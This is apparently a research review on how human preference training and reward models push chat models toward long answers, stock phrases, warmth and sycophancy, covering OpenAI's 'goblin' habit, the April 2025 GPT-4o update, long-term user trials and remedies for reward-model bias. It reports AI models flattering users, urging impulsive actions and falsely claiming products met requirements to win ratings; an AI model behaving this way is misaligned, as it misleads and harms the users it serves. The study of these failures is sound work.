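Once nearly all of a model's answers share a feature, raters rarely see a pair in which only one answer has it. If a share p of the answers have the feature, and a rater sees two independent answers to the same prompt, the chance that exactly one has it is 2p(1 − p). That is 18 pairs in 100 when p is 10%, 49 when p is 43%, and only about two when p is 99%. Even if every rater disliked the feature by then, they would have to choose on some other basis in the other 98 pairs, and those votes would not show the developer their dislike.

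A reward model trained on those votes may learn neither a bonus nor a penalty for the feature. The habit then persists, because the next round of training starts from a model that already has it. With b at zero, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(0), or 1, so the share stays at 99%.

If the data contained enough mixed pairs for the reward model to learn the dislike, even a fairly mild one would make the feature much less common. The calculation is the same as for a slight preference. With β at 0.05, a feature that won only 42 votes in 100 would fall from 99% of answers to about 13%.

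Developers can create mixed pairs by comparing their model's answers with those of other models, but this fails if the other models share the habit. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found this problem with values. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Standard training methods could not learn a preference for traditional values from the PRISM dataset, even though its answers also came from 21 models.

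Style may be easier to vary than content. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed in style and tone, so mixing models can show that raters dislike bullet points even where it can't show that they want religious advice. It would help less with a phrase that all the models had picked up from one another's writing. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds that reward models can favour the phrasing of particular model families, which could further raise a familiar phrase's score.

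OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one such habit spread between the company's models. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI traced much of the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for that personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

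OpenAI meant the signal to encourage playful language but does not say whether it came from human choices, so the case is weak evidence about raters' tastes. It does show that a habit can spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples in later training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than its predecessor did, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

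## Why do single comparisons miss what long use reveals?

In a single comparison, a rater reads each answer once, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may judge it differently. A phrase that is pleasant at first can become irritating after many repetitions. Users can also stop enjoying a chatbot's manner without coming to dislike it, which psychologists call habituation. A bad answer may cause harm hours after the rating. Some faults appear only in unusual conversations, which a test with a few thousand people may never include.

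Repetition and habituation emerge only when the same person uses a model for a long time. A delayed consequence can follow from a single answer, and a rare fault can show up across many users even if each uses the model briefly. The claim that stylistic problems appear "only in long use" conflates these problems.

### The twentieth "Great question!"

Suppose, for illustration, that the first "Great question!" a user reads gives 1 unit of pleasure, and each later one gives 0.1 less than the one before. The k-th then gives 1 − 0.1(k − 1) units, and the first n together give n(1 − 0.05(n − 1)).

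| Occurrence | What it is worth | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 11th | 0 | 5.5 |
| 12th | −0.1 | 5.4 |
| 21st | −1 | 0 |
| 22nd | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 40th | −2.9 | −38 |

In this invented example, the phrase irritates the user from the twelfth occurrence on, and after the twenty-second the user would have been better off never seeing it. A rater seeing the phrase for the first time reports only the top row. That report is accurate, but it poorly predicts how the user will feel after forty occurrences. A real curve might level off as users learn to skip the phrase.

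OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" in a ChatGPT answer harmless and even charming, but says the model's habit of mentioning goblins became hard to miss over several generations. How soon users noticed probably depended on which personality they had chosen. Based on OpenAI's figures, goblins were nearly 80 times as common in the Nerdy personality's responses as in the rest of ChatGPT's. Users who chose Nerdy could have tired of goblins quickly, while many others may have seen one or none.

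Raters, though, often read far more answers than an ordinary user does. A contractor who judges 200 pairs reads 400 answers. If one in ten opens with "Great question!", the contractor sees the phrase 40 times. Based on the table above, the contractor should be very tired of it by then and should start voting against answers that use it.

Single comparisons can pick up some weariness with a phrase, because raters are influenced by what they have already read. Juzek and Ward's raters turned down abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. But comparisons pick up this weariness only after a phrase has spread far enough to annoy raters.

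But many raters never get that much exposure. Most app users in Scale AI's Showdown made three comparisons or fewer. Contractors who judge hundreds of pairs often read several models' answers to strangers' questions, and may not care that a phrase is repeated.

Raters also judge a phrase before it becomes repetitive, because developers collect comparisons before the training that spreads it. If one answer in ten has the phrase at that point, a rater who reads 40 answers sees it about four times and still enjoys it, while a user who reads 40 answers from the trained model may see it 40 times. By then, new raters seldom see pairs in which only one answer has the phrase, so they have few chances to vote against it.

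A developer could measure how much weariness with a repeated phrase affects the data by sorting each rater's votes by how often that rater had already seen the phrase. If the preference for it shrinks as the count rises, the later votes are a better guide to what regular users will think.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The best evidence on habituation comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, using a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it runs. Adding the vector made the model seek a relationship with the user. It joked, showed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and confided in the user. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal. The researchers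 used five strengths between −1 and +1, with 0 being the ordinary model. In a test with 297 people, each increase in strength made the model seem warmer and more human, with little loss of coherence.

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. Researchers randomly decided which of the five versions each person used, whether they discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and after each conversation rated it from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session with one of the five versions and answered another survey about a month later.

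In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people warming to the relationship-avoiding versions, and a single comparison would miss both that and the decline in ratings of the relationship-seeking ones.

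The more engaging version's advantage shrank over twenty sessions but did not reverse, so a developer would have picked that version after one session or after twenty, though the case for it was weaker after twenty. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but we can't tell from the trial whether it would have disappeared or settled at a few points. Each person used only one version, so side-by-side viewing can't have inflated the gap on the first day.

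Ratings of helpfulness, by contrast, differed by only 0.2 points on average between the friendly and cold versions, well within chance, and the gap did not change noticeably over the month. The friendly manner made the chatbot more fun but did not make it seem more useful, and a developer could have found this lack of effect in the first session by asking users about usefulness.

Engagement peaked at a friendliness strength of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the displays of emotion and claims of lived experience were strongest. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same behaviour, and the median 2025 model scored about +0.28.

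While the appeal of the friendly versions faded, people grew more attached. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings were 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the friendlier ones. Much of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose the chatbot.

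After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers found no such effect in the single-session group. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% of those who had used it for a month did. Their odds were twice those of people who had used it once, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

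Kirk and colleagues found no effect of friendliness on emotional or social health after four weeks, which makes people's growing attachment more worrying. By their classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A developer who tracked only how engaging people found each conversation would have missed this pattern.

The steering vector changed many things at once, so the trial provides limited evidence about any one stylistic habit. It also made the model more sycophantic on a standard test. The loss of appeal could have come from the jokes, the confidences or the agreement.

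People's general views about chatbots seem to change less than their enjoyment of a particular one. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed participants from PRISM almost two years later. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, and someone can still want a friendly assistant while tiring of its catchphrases. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that heavy use changes most of what people want.

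No published trial seems to have varied only a modern chatbot's enthusiasm, hedging or stock phrases and followed the same users for weeks. Long trials were scarce before language models too. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, a review of work on robots and virtual characters, counts an interaction as long-term once its novelty has worn off, and found only four papers that studied engagement for that long.

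A study of a scripted virtual exercise coach offers limited evidence about the effects of repetition. About two dozen older adults were more eager to keep talking to the coach when its wording, order of topics and background picture varied. Here too, though, what people enjoyed differed from what helped them, because they walked more when the coach repeated itself.

### Agreement may keep its appeal

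Agreement does not seem to wear off in the same way. One of the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 adults in the United States for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, and each person had 12 conversations. A fourth group used no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone and formatting, so they differed mainly in how they treated the user's opinions. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

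People felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot from the start. That feeling grew over the three weeks, faster than it did with the neutral chatbot, even though neither chatbot had access to earlier conversations. Participants also consistently rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful. Ratings of mood and certainty stayed level or fell slightly. A developer relying on these ratings would have picked the sycophantic chatbot after a single session and again after three weeks.

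This conflicts with the British trial, in which the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with the friendlier versions. The two trials used different models, and half of the British participants talked about policy. Users may also tire of jokes and personal confidences but not of agreement, because agreement responds to what they have just said. To test this, researchers would have to vary friendliness and agreement separately in one long trial.

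The sycophantic chatbot's drawbacks appeared outside the conversations. Its users reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had registered the satisfaction measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. That shift appeared early in the study and lasted throughout.

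Other work suggests that such harms are small or depend on the person. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly overall in social health or relationships. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in social satisfaction. It also compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so it did not test whether a flattering chatbot is worse than a neutral one.

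Using a chatbot can change what a person prefers, so a later rating is not necessarily truer than an early one. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 981 people talk to a chatbot for five minutes a day. Only conversations that turned personal made people more inclined to take personal issues to an AI and less inclined to take them to another person. Someone who prefers a flattering chatbot after a month may have discovered its merits or may have grown used to being flattered, and another rating at the end of the month wouldn't show which.

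### After the rating

Some faults can be discovered from a single answer, but only when the user acts on it, after the rating has been submitted. For example, a cook who trusts a model's confident answer and boils an egg for five minutes won't find out that the yolk is still runny until they cut it open.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how learning the outcome of a purchase affects ratings. They trained two shopping assistants from the same small model, using the preferences of a larger language model that played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. The simulated customer judged one assistant's conversations as soon as they ended, but judged the other's only after learning something about how the purchase had turned out.

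The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate in the table comes from that last choice. The outcome score is −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that met it.

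| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Customers rated the two assistants equally at first. Those who used the worse one would, on average, have been better off buying nothing, but they didn't know it. They changed their opinion after learning a single fact, without using the assistant again.

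The assistant trained on immediate feedback failed more through false claims than through style. For example, it would say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. A language model supplied all the training feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that human raters would have taught the assistant to mislead. It does show that people's satisfaction right after a conversation can fail to reflect whether the advice was good. Style can make this worse, since the crowdworkers in Hosking's study missed more errors in assertive text.

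Ratings from everyday use weakly support the same conclusion. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, and asked again when they opened an email on a similar subject, on average 44 hours later. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, most of which were about homework. Their trust ratings changed for 40 conversations and fell for 32 of those. One participant, fully confident in ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, had told colleagues about it and then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

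With eight participants, one or two people could account for most of the fall. Trust was also the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change, and only barely. The repeated questions may also have influenced participants, one of whom said the surveys had drawn attention to how readily the chatbot gave approval. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore call their findings exploratory.

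Developers may be able to learn part of what hindsight reveals right away by asking people a different question. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots for subjective personal questions, compared answers from ordinary models with answers from versions retrained with Direct Preference Optimization. People favoured the ordinary models when asked only for their immediate preference. They chose the retrained versions more often when asked for a preference that took self-discovery into account, though not clearly more than half the time.

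People with a job to do may judge a model by how well it helps them do it, even without being asked to. Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that someone comparing isolated answers can be swayed by long, chatty ones, while someone debugging code will settle on whichever model gets it working fastest. This is a commentator's opinion, not a measurement, but it would explain why Claude's reputation among users in 2024 was better than its place on Arena.

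### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of short-term feedback is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose problems became plain within days. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test comparing a small group of users who had the new version with other users. The results suggested that people liked it, and most of the company's other tests looked good. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and decided to release the update.

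The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI writes that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as it should. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

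OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This is a plausible account of the training, since a thumbs-up records how an answer felt at that moment. It is a less convincing account of how the fault came to light, because apart from the people in the A/B test, nobody had used the update for more than about three days by that Sunday.

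The number of users had changed far more than the length of use. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. Suppose that in one conversation in 10,000, the user describes a reckless plan that a good assistant would question. A test of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no such case. If each weekly user has one conversation, the full release produces 50,000 such cases a week.

A much larger test might still have missed the problem, because OpenAI was looking at aggregate figures and one conversation in 10,000 barely changes an average. The user with the reckless plan may also have given the response a thumbs-up.

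Long use could have played some part. Someone who talks to ChatGPT all day can see the same flattery dozens of times in a weekend, so three days is enough for the repetition to become annoying. But the expert testers had noticed something before release, without weeks of use or millions of users. OpenAI had asked them how the model behaved, whereas a thumbs-up button records only whether the user liked an answer.

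### What shows up at once

Developers can detect raters' preference for long, formatted answers in single comparisons, without a long trial. The same is true of the preference for a cheerful tone in Arena votes and the penalty for stated doubt. However, people may come to regret rewarding these styles only after longer use.

Users can feel some of the regret early. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed, the average answer from Wang and colleagues' Llama 3.3 took about two minutes to read before training with the English reward model and about seven minutes afterwards. A user who wanted one fact spends that extra time on the first day. A rater who skims both answers and picks the fuller one doesn't, and would be no more likely to notice the extra reading time after a month of skimming.

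## What reduces these biases, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce these biases by editing the preference data, correcting the reward model, asking people for a different kind of feedback, or writing down how the chat model should behave and testing whether it does. Most published measurements are of the data and the reward model. They show that a specific bias in a reward model is fairly easy to reduce. It is harder to show that a chat model trained with the corrected reward model is better, and few researchers have checked this closely.

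### Changing the preference data

The bluntest remedy for length bias is to balance the data by deleting pairs until length no longer predicts which answer raters preferred. When Singhal and colleagues did this on general questions, their reward model did barely better than guessing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 published remedies and collects the other results for this one. On technical questions, balancing removed nearly all of the correlation between length and score, and simulated raters preferred the resulting chat model to an ordinarily trained one 57% of the time. On synthetic conversations, the correlation hardly changed, and simulated raters preferred the balanced model 44% of the time. In another team's test, the chat model trained with balanced data wrote shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o preferred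 the ordinary version by 45% to 25%. Deleting pairs also removes other information the reward model could have learned from, including cases where the longer answer won because it was right.

Developers can reverse the labels on biased pairs instead of discarding the pairs. Movva and colleagues made a reward model much safer by reversing up to 1,000 votes against refusals, but they had a clear idea of which votes were wrong. To do the same for bullet points, a developer would have to decide which of the bulleted responses that raters preferred were unhelpful.

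Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs in which the rejected answer has a given feature, such as jargon, and the preferred answer doesn't. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had compared reward models with people on five features, started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. Suppose raters preferred "eleven minutes for a hard yolk" to "boil it for half an hour". The new pair keeps the preferred answer but changes the rejected one to "subject the egg to thirty minutes of thermal denaturation". Nobody has to rate this pair, because jargon is unlikely to make the worse answer the better one. The added pairs offset the ordinary ones in which the answer with jargon tends to be preferred.

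The researchers trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and some Arena votes. Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model and most people disagree, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with more of a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Both measures varied widely between features. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

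| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The two increases occurred because, before the extra training, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often. Training them to score these features lower moved them further from human choices. A developer therefore needs to know the direction and size of each error before correcting it, which takes human judgements of matched pairs. For sycophancy, a developer might accept the extra disagreement, since matching people's taste for flattery isn't obviously the goal. RewardBench is also a coarse check, and the study did not train a chat model with the corrected reward models.

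### Correcting the reward model

Other methods leave the preference data unchanged. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF and added a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. They alternated between training the small network for eight steps to improve its predictions and training the reward model for eight steps on raters' choices. During its steps, they penalized the reward model if its scores correlated with the small network's predictions.

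The small network's curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. The usual length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token, so it will subtract too little from short answers or too much from long ones.

With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised accuracy from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer, but lowered it from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they had preferred the longer one. Zhao and colleagues regard the loss as the removal of a shortcut, since a model that always picked the longer answer would get all of those latter pairs right. That is partly true, but their penalty aims for no correlation between length and score. If longer answers are more often correct, as they were for the first of the two invented groups of raters described earlier, aiming for no correlation lowers the scores of correct answers.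 Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may really want the extra detail.

Correcting the reward model improved the chat models trained on its labels. After Direct Preference Optimization, answers averaged 174 tokens with the corrected reward model and 254 with the uncorrected one. After an adjustment for length, GPT-4 judged the trained model better than its starting point 62.2% of the time with the corrected reward model and 58.6% with the uncorrected one.

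*One Bias After Another* describes a way to edit a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. To find the part of h that represents hedging, the researchers fed in the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged h over each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. They then removed that direction from every answer:

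h′ = h − α(p · h)p

α sets the strength of the edit, and at α = 1 nothing along p can affect the score. Before the edit, adding a hedge to the correct answer cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. After it, the models penalised hedges less. They still favoured the direct version on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but favoured the hedged version on questions where they had been wrong.

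The same method reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older reward model. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the data to discourage long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The method reduced this error too.

The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer general test, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the hedging edit did not change it. The researchers' statistical test rules out only a loss of more than five points, a generous margin. The right strength for a related edit, against answers labelled with high confidence, depends on the model. At full strength, this edit raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

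The method failed on sycophancy. On questions they could answer, the reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without also making the models favour users' correct suggestions less, or causing other damage. Raters in HH-RLHF favoured agreement mainly when the user's view had merit, so a reward model trained on similar choices may have no separate direction for unjustified agreement.

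Both methods require choosing the bias in advance. BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues tested on Arena votes that went against the longer answer, automates part of that choice. It changes only the last set of weights, which turn h into a score. The researchers prepare a separate edit for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They limit each edit's strength to keep any loss of accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs within a set amount. For a new set of answers, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top few edits. This step doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

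Across five reward models, agreement with voters on the Arena-StyleConflict pairs rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. Scores on two other tests of bias rose by 8.3 and 6.9 points. But the longer answer always lost in Arena-StyleConflict, so any edit that lowers the scores of long answers will raise agreement there, whether or not the change is justified. And because BiasReducer selects edits without using preference data, it can't distinguish an attribute that misleads the reward model from one that affects the score for good reason, and the accuracy budget is the only safeguard against confusing the two.

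The better evidence comes from training two chat models with one of the reward models, before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers.

| Chat model | Trained with | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Not yet trained | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
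| Llama-3.2-3B | Not yet trained | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Editing prevented most or all of the growth in length without lowering judged quality. The reward model used here had gained the most from editing on two of the three tests, so other reward models may benefit less.

### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

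Lamparth and colleagues argue that training against a corrected reward model can give the chat model a different bias, which they call reward bias substitution. This can happen only if the reward model also favours another feature that adds nothing to quality, and that feature is linked to the corrected one in the answers the chat model tends to write.

A hypothetical example shows why the link matters. Half of a model's answers are long and half sound confident. The reward model gives a bonus for each trait, large enough that training triples the weight of any answer with that trait. The developer then removes the length bonus.

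| In the starting model | Confident answers with both bonuses | Confident answers without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of long answers hedge, and 80% of short ones are confident | 62% | 75% |
| Length and confidence are unrelated | 75% | 75% |
| 80% of long answers are confident, and 80% of short ones hedge | 85% | 75% |

Removing the length bonus always brings the share of confident answers to 75%, the level the confidence bonus produces by itself. If long answers tend to hedge, the length bonus had been keeping the share below that level, so removing it makes confident answers more common. If long answers tend to be confident, removing it reduces both length and confidence.

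Correcting for length could strengthen other biases. Hedging takes words, so penalising length may discourage it, and reward models already tend to favour confident wording. Agreement may also be linked to brevity. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. However, when the researchers measured agreement using the models' separate one-word verdicts on the same posts, they found no reliable link with length.

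They also tested the argument by training the small chat model Llama-3.2-3B against a recent reward model and subtracting points for every token. They did four runs at each penalty strength.

| | Before training | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
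| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Under the strong penalty, the model became more confident and much less accurate on trivia, but a developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty had worked. The experiment is weaker evidence that training pressure shifted from length to confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 19 points wider than in training without a penalty, but 15 of those points came from lost accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also did not test directly whether the reward model gave higher scores to more confident answers. The model's tendency to agree with the user showed no clear change.

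The strong penalty overcorrected, making answers much shorter than they were before training. The medium penalty roughly cancelled the growth in length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. The results are a good argument against penalising length heavily, but they don't show that a correction of the right size does similar harm.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model with the same correction can lead to a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a substitution or an overcorrection, depending only on the chat model that the developer starts from. Ordinary tests of reward models can miss these differences because they score a fixed set of answers, so they give the same result in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not establish how common they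 are. A second proof shows that a developer can tell the cases apart by measuring both quality and the other unwanted features in the trained model's own answers.

None of the 30 remedies in the review came with all of those measurements. For Bias Fitting, one of the 30, GPT-4 judged that the chat models wrote better answers, but Zhao and colleagues did not report whether the models also became more confident or more agreeable. Assessing Bharadwaj and colleagues' method this way would require a trained chat model. The results for BiasReducer, which appeared after the review, are more complete because they include sycophancy, which fell along with length. This is evidence that the method did not replace length bias with a bias towards agreement in those two models, though the main results don't cover confidence.

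Lamparth and Fein, who also led the work on *One Bias After Another*, retested its length edit alongside an earlier correction that subtracts the score predicted from an answer's length. They had each of five reward models pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all prompts together, the earlier correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a chat model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12, with most of the reward models now favouring shorter answers. The earlier correction improved the chosen answers for two reward models and worsened them for two. The edit from *One Bias After Another* weakened the correlation within prompts for all five and improved the chosen answers for four, but made them clearly worse for the fifth.

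### Asking users for better feedback

Unlike corrections to a reward model, hindsight ratings can add information that the original raters never had. In the shopping experiment, customers regretted far fewer purchases when the assistant had been trained on hindsight feedback. But that feedback came from a simulated customer, and the outcome was readily available. A developer seldom learns whether a user's egg came out right, and knowing that would reveal little about whether "Great question!" has become tiresome.

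Longer trials could reveal that weariness, but they are slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a four-week trial of each would have taken up much of the time between releases. Longer trials also may not change the decision, since people who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks still rated it more helpful than a neutral one.

Reactions from real users are quick and plentiful, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

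For example, suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add 0.5. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the answer's combined score by 0.22 points. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, flattery raises the score by 0.02, even though each signal still scores flattery the same way. Testing the thumbs ratings alone could not reveal this, because the result depends on how the two signals are weighted.

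### Written rules, expert testers and a choice of tone

A developer can also define good style explicitly. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations to back them.

Written rules for raters have limits too. HelpSteer3's guidelines favoured the shorter of two tied answers, yet training on its English data still made a chat model far wordier. The rule applies only to ties, and in other pairs a longer answer may win because of either its content or its appearance.

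Rules can take effect faster if they are given as instructions to a finished model, because this requires no retraining, but the model keeps the habit it learned. OpenAI used such instructions to try to limit the harm from the update before it could restore the old version.

OpenAI also committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when tests with users look good. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback. These changes make it harder for good user ratings to outweigh testers' unease, as they did in April. They also give a few employees' taste more influence, and people who volunteer for early versions may differ from ordinary users. OpenAI announced these plans within days of withdrawing the update, too early to know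 how well they would work.

Where users simply disagree about tone or layout, letting them choose makes more sense than a single rule. A setting could give paragraphs to the minority who prefer them and keep lists for everyone else. People can describe this kind of preference fairly well, since PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers rewarded length less.

Letting users choose a warmer tone is riskier. Lamparth and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained five models on example conversations in a warmer style, without any preference data. The models became about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false beliefs, which someone who selects a friendly tone has not asked for. Training a model to offer an optional tone may also affect people who never select it. When ChatGPT was trained for its optional Nerdy personality, mentions of goblins spread to the rest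 of its answers.
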